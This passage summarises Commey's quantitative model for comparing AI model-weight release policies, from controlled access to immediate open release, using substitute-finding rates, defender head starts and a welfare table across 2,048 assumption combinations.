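- immediate release with default safeguards
- immediate release with minimal restrictions

The model has three groups of users. If the developer withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries can look for a substitute, for example by stealing a similar model or using a foreign one. Defenders can look for substitutes too. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get.

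Commey assumes that, under controlled access, each sophisticated adversary or defender has a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. If the rate is λ per year, the share still without one after t years is e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ. The baseline λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, who wait 1.05 years on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who wait 1.43. After one year, 39% of these adversaries and 50% of the defenders still have no substitute. If the weights are equally useful to both groups, immediate release therefore raises the defenders' expected capability at that point more than the sophisticated adversaries'. It also gives opportunistic attackers something they would otherwise lack.

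Giving defenders early access helps only if they put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protections at rate μ and have exclusive access for τ years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. At the baseline, with μ = 2.5 and the best period of 1.72 years, it is 72%. If defenders deploy at a rate of 0.5 and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4, a one-year head start works only 11% of the time.

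Commey then combines the benefits of access, the harm from misuse and a one-time penalty because nobody can recall the weights. The table shows each policy's resulting welfare at the baseline (higher is better) and the share of 2,048 combinations of assumptions in which that policy was best.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
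| Selected defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges of the assumptions to illustrate how the policies compare and did not estimate them from data, so the shares aren't probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. The model is more useful for showing which facts a release decision depends on than for choosing a policy.

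It also simplifies the differences between holders of the same weights. Each user either has an adequate model or doesn't, and in the baseline everyone can use a released model immediately. Unequal compute enters only indirectly, for example through how useful the weights are to each group. Steep returns to inference compute change several of these inputs. Opportunistic misuse falls, which favours release. Sophisticated adversaries may gain more from the weights relative to defenders, which favours giving selected defenders a head start. Fewer small organisations can contribute to defence, which weakens the case for immediate release with safeguards. The model does not determine which effect is largest in general.

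Commey's extension adds a delay before each group can put released weights to use. At the baseline, immediate release with safeguards then beats a head start for selected defenders only if defenders as a whole are ready sooner than sophisticated adversaries. Commey tested delays of up to nine months, but a thousandfold shortage of compute could delay defenders by three or four years.
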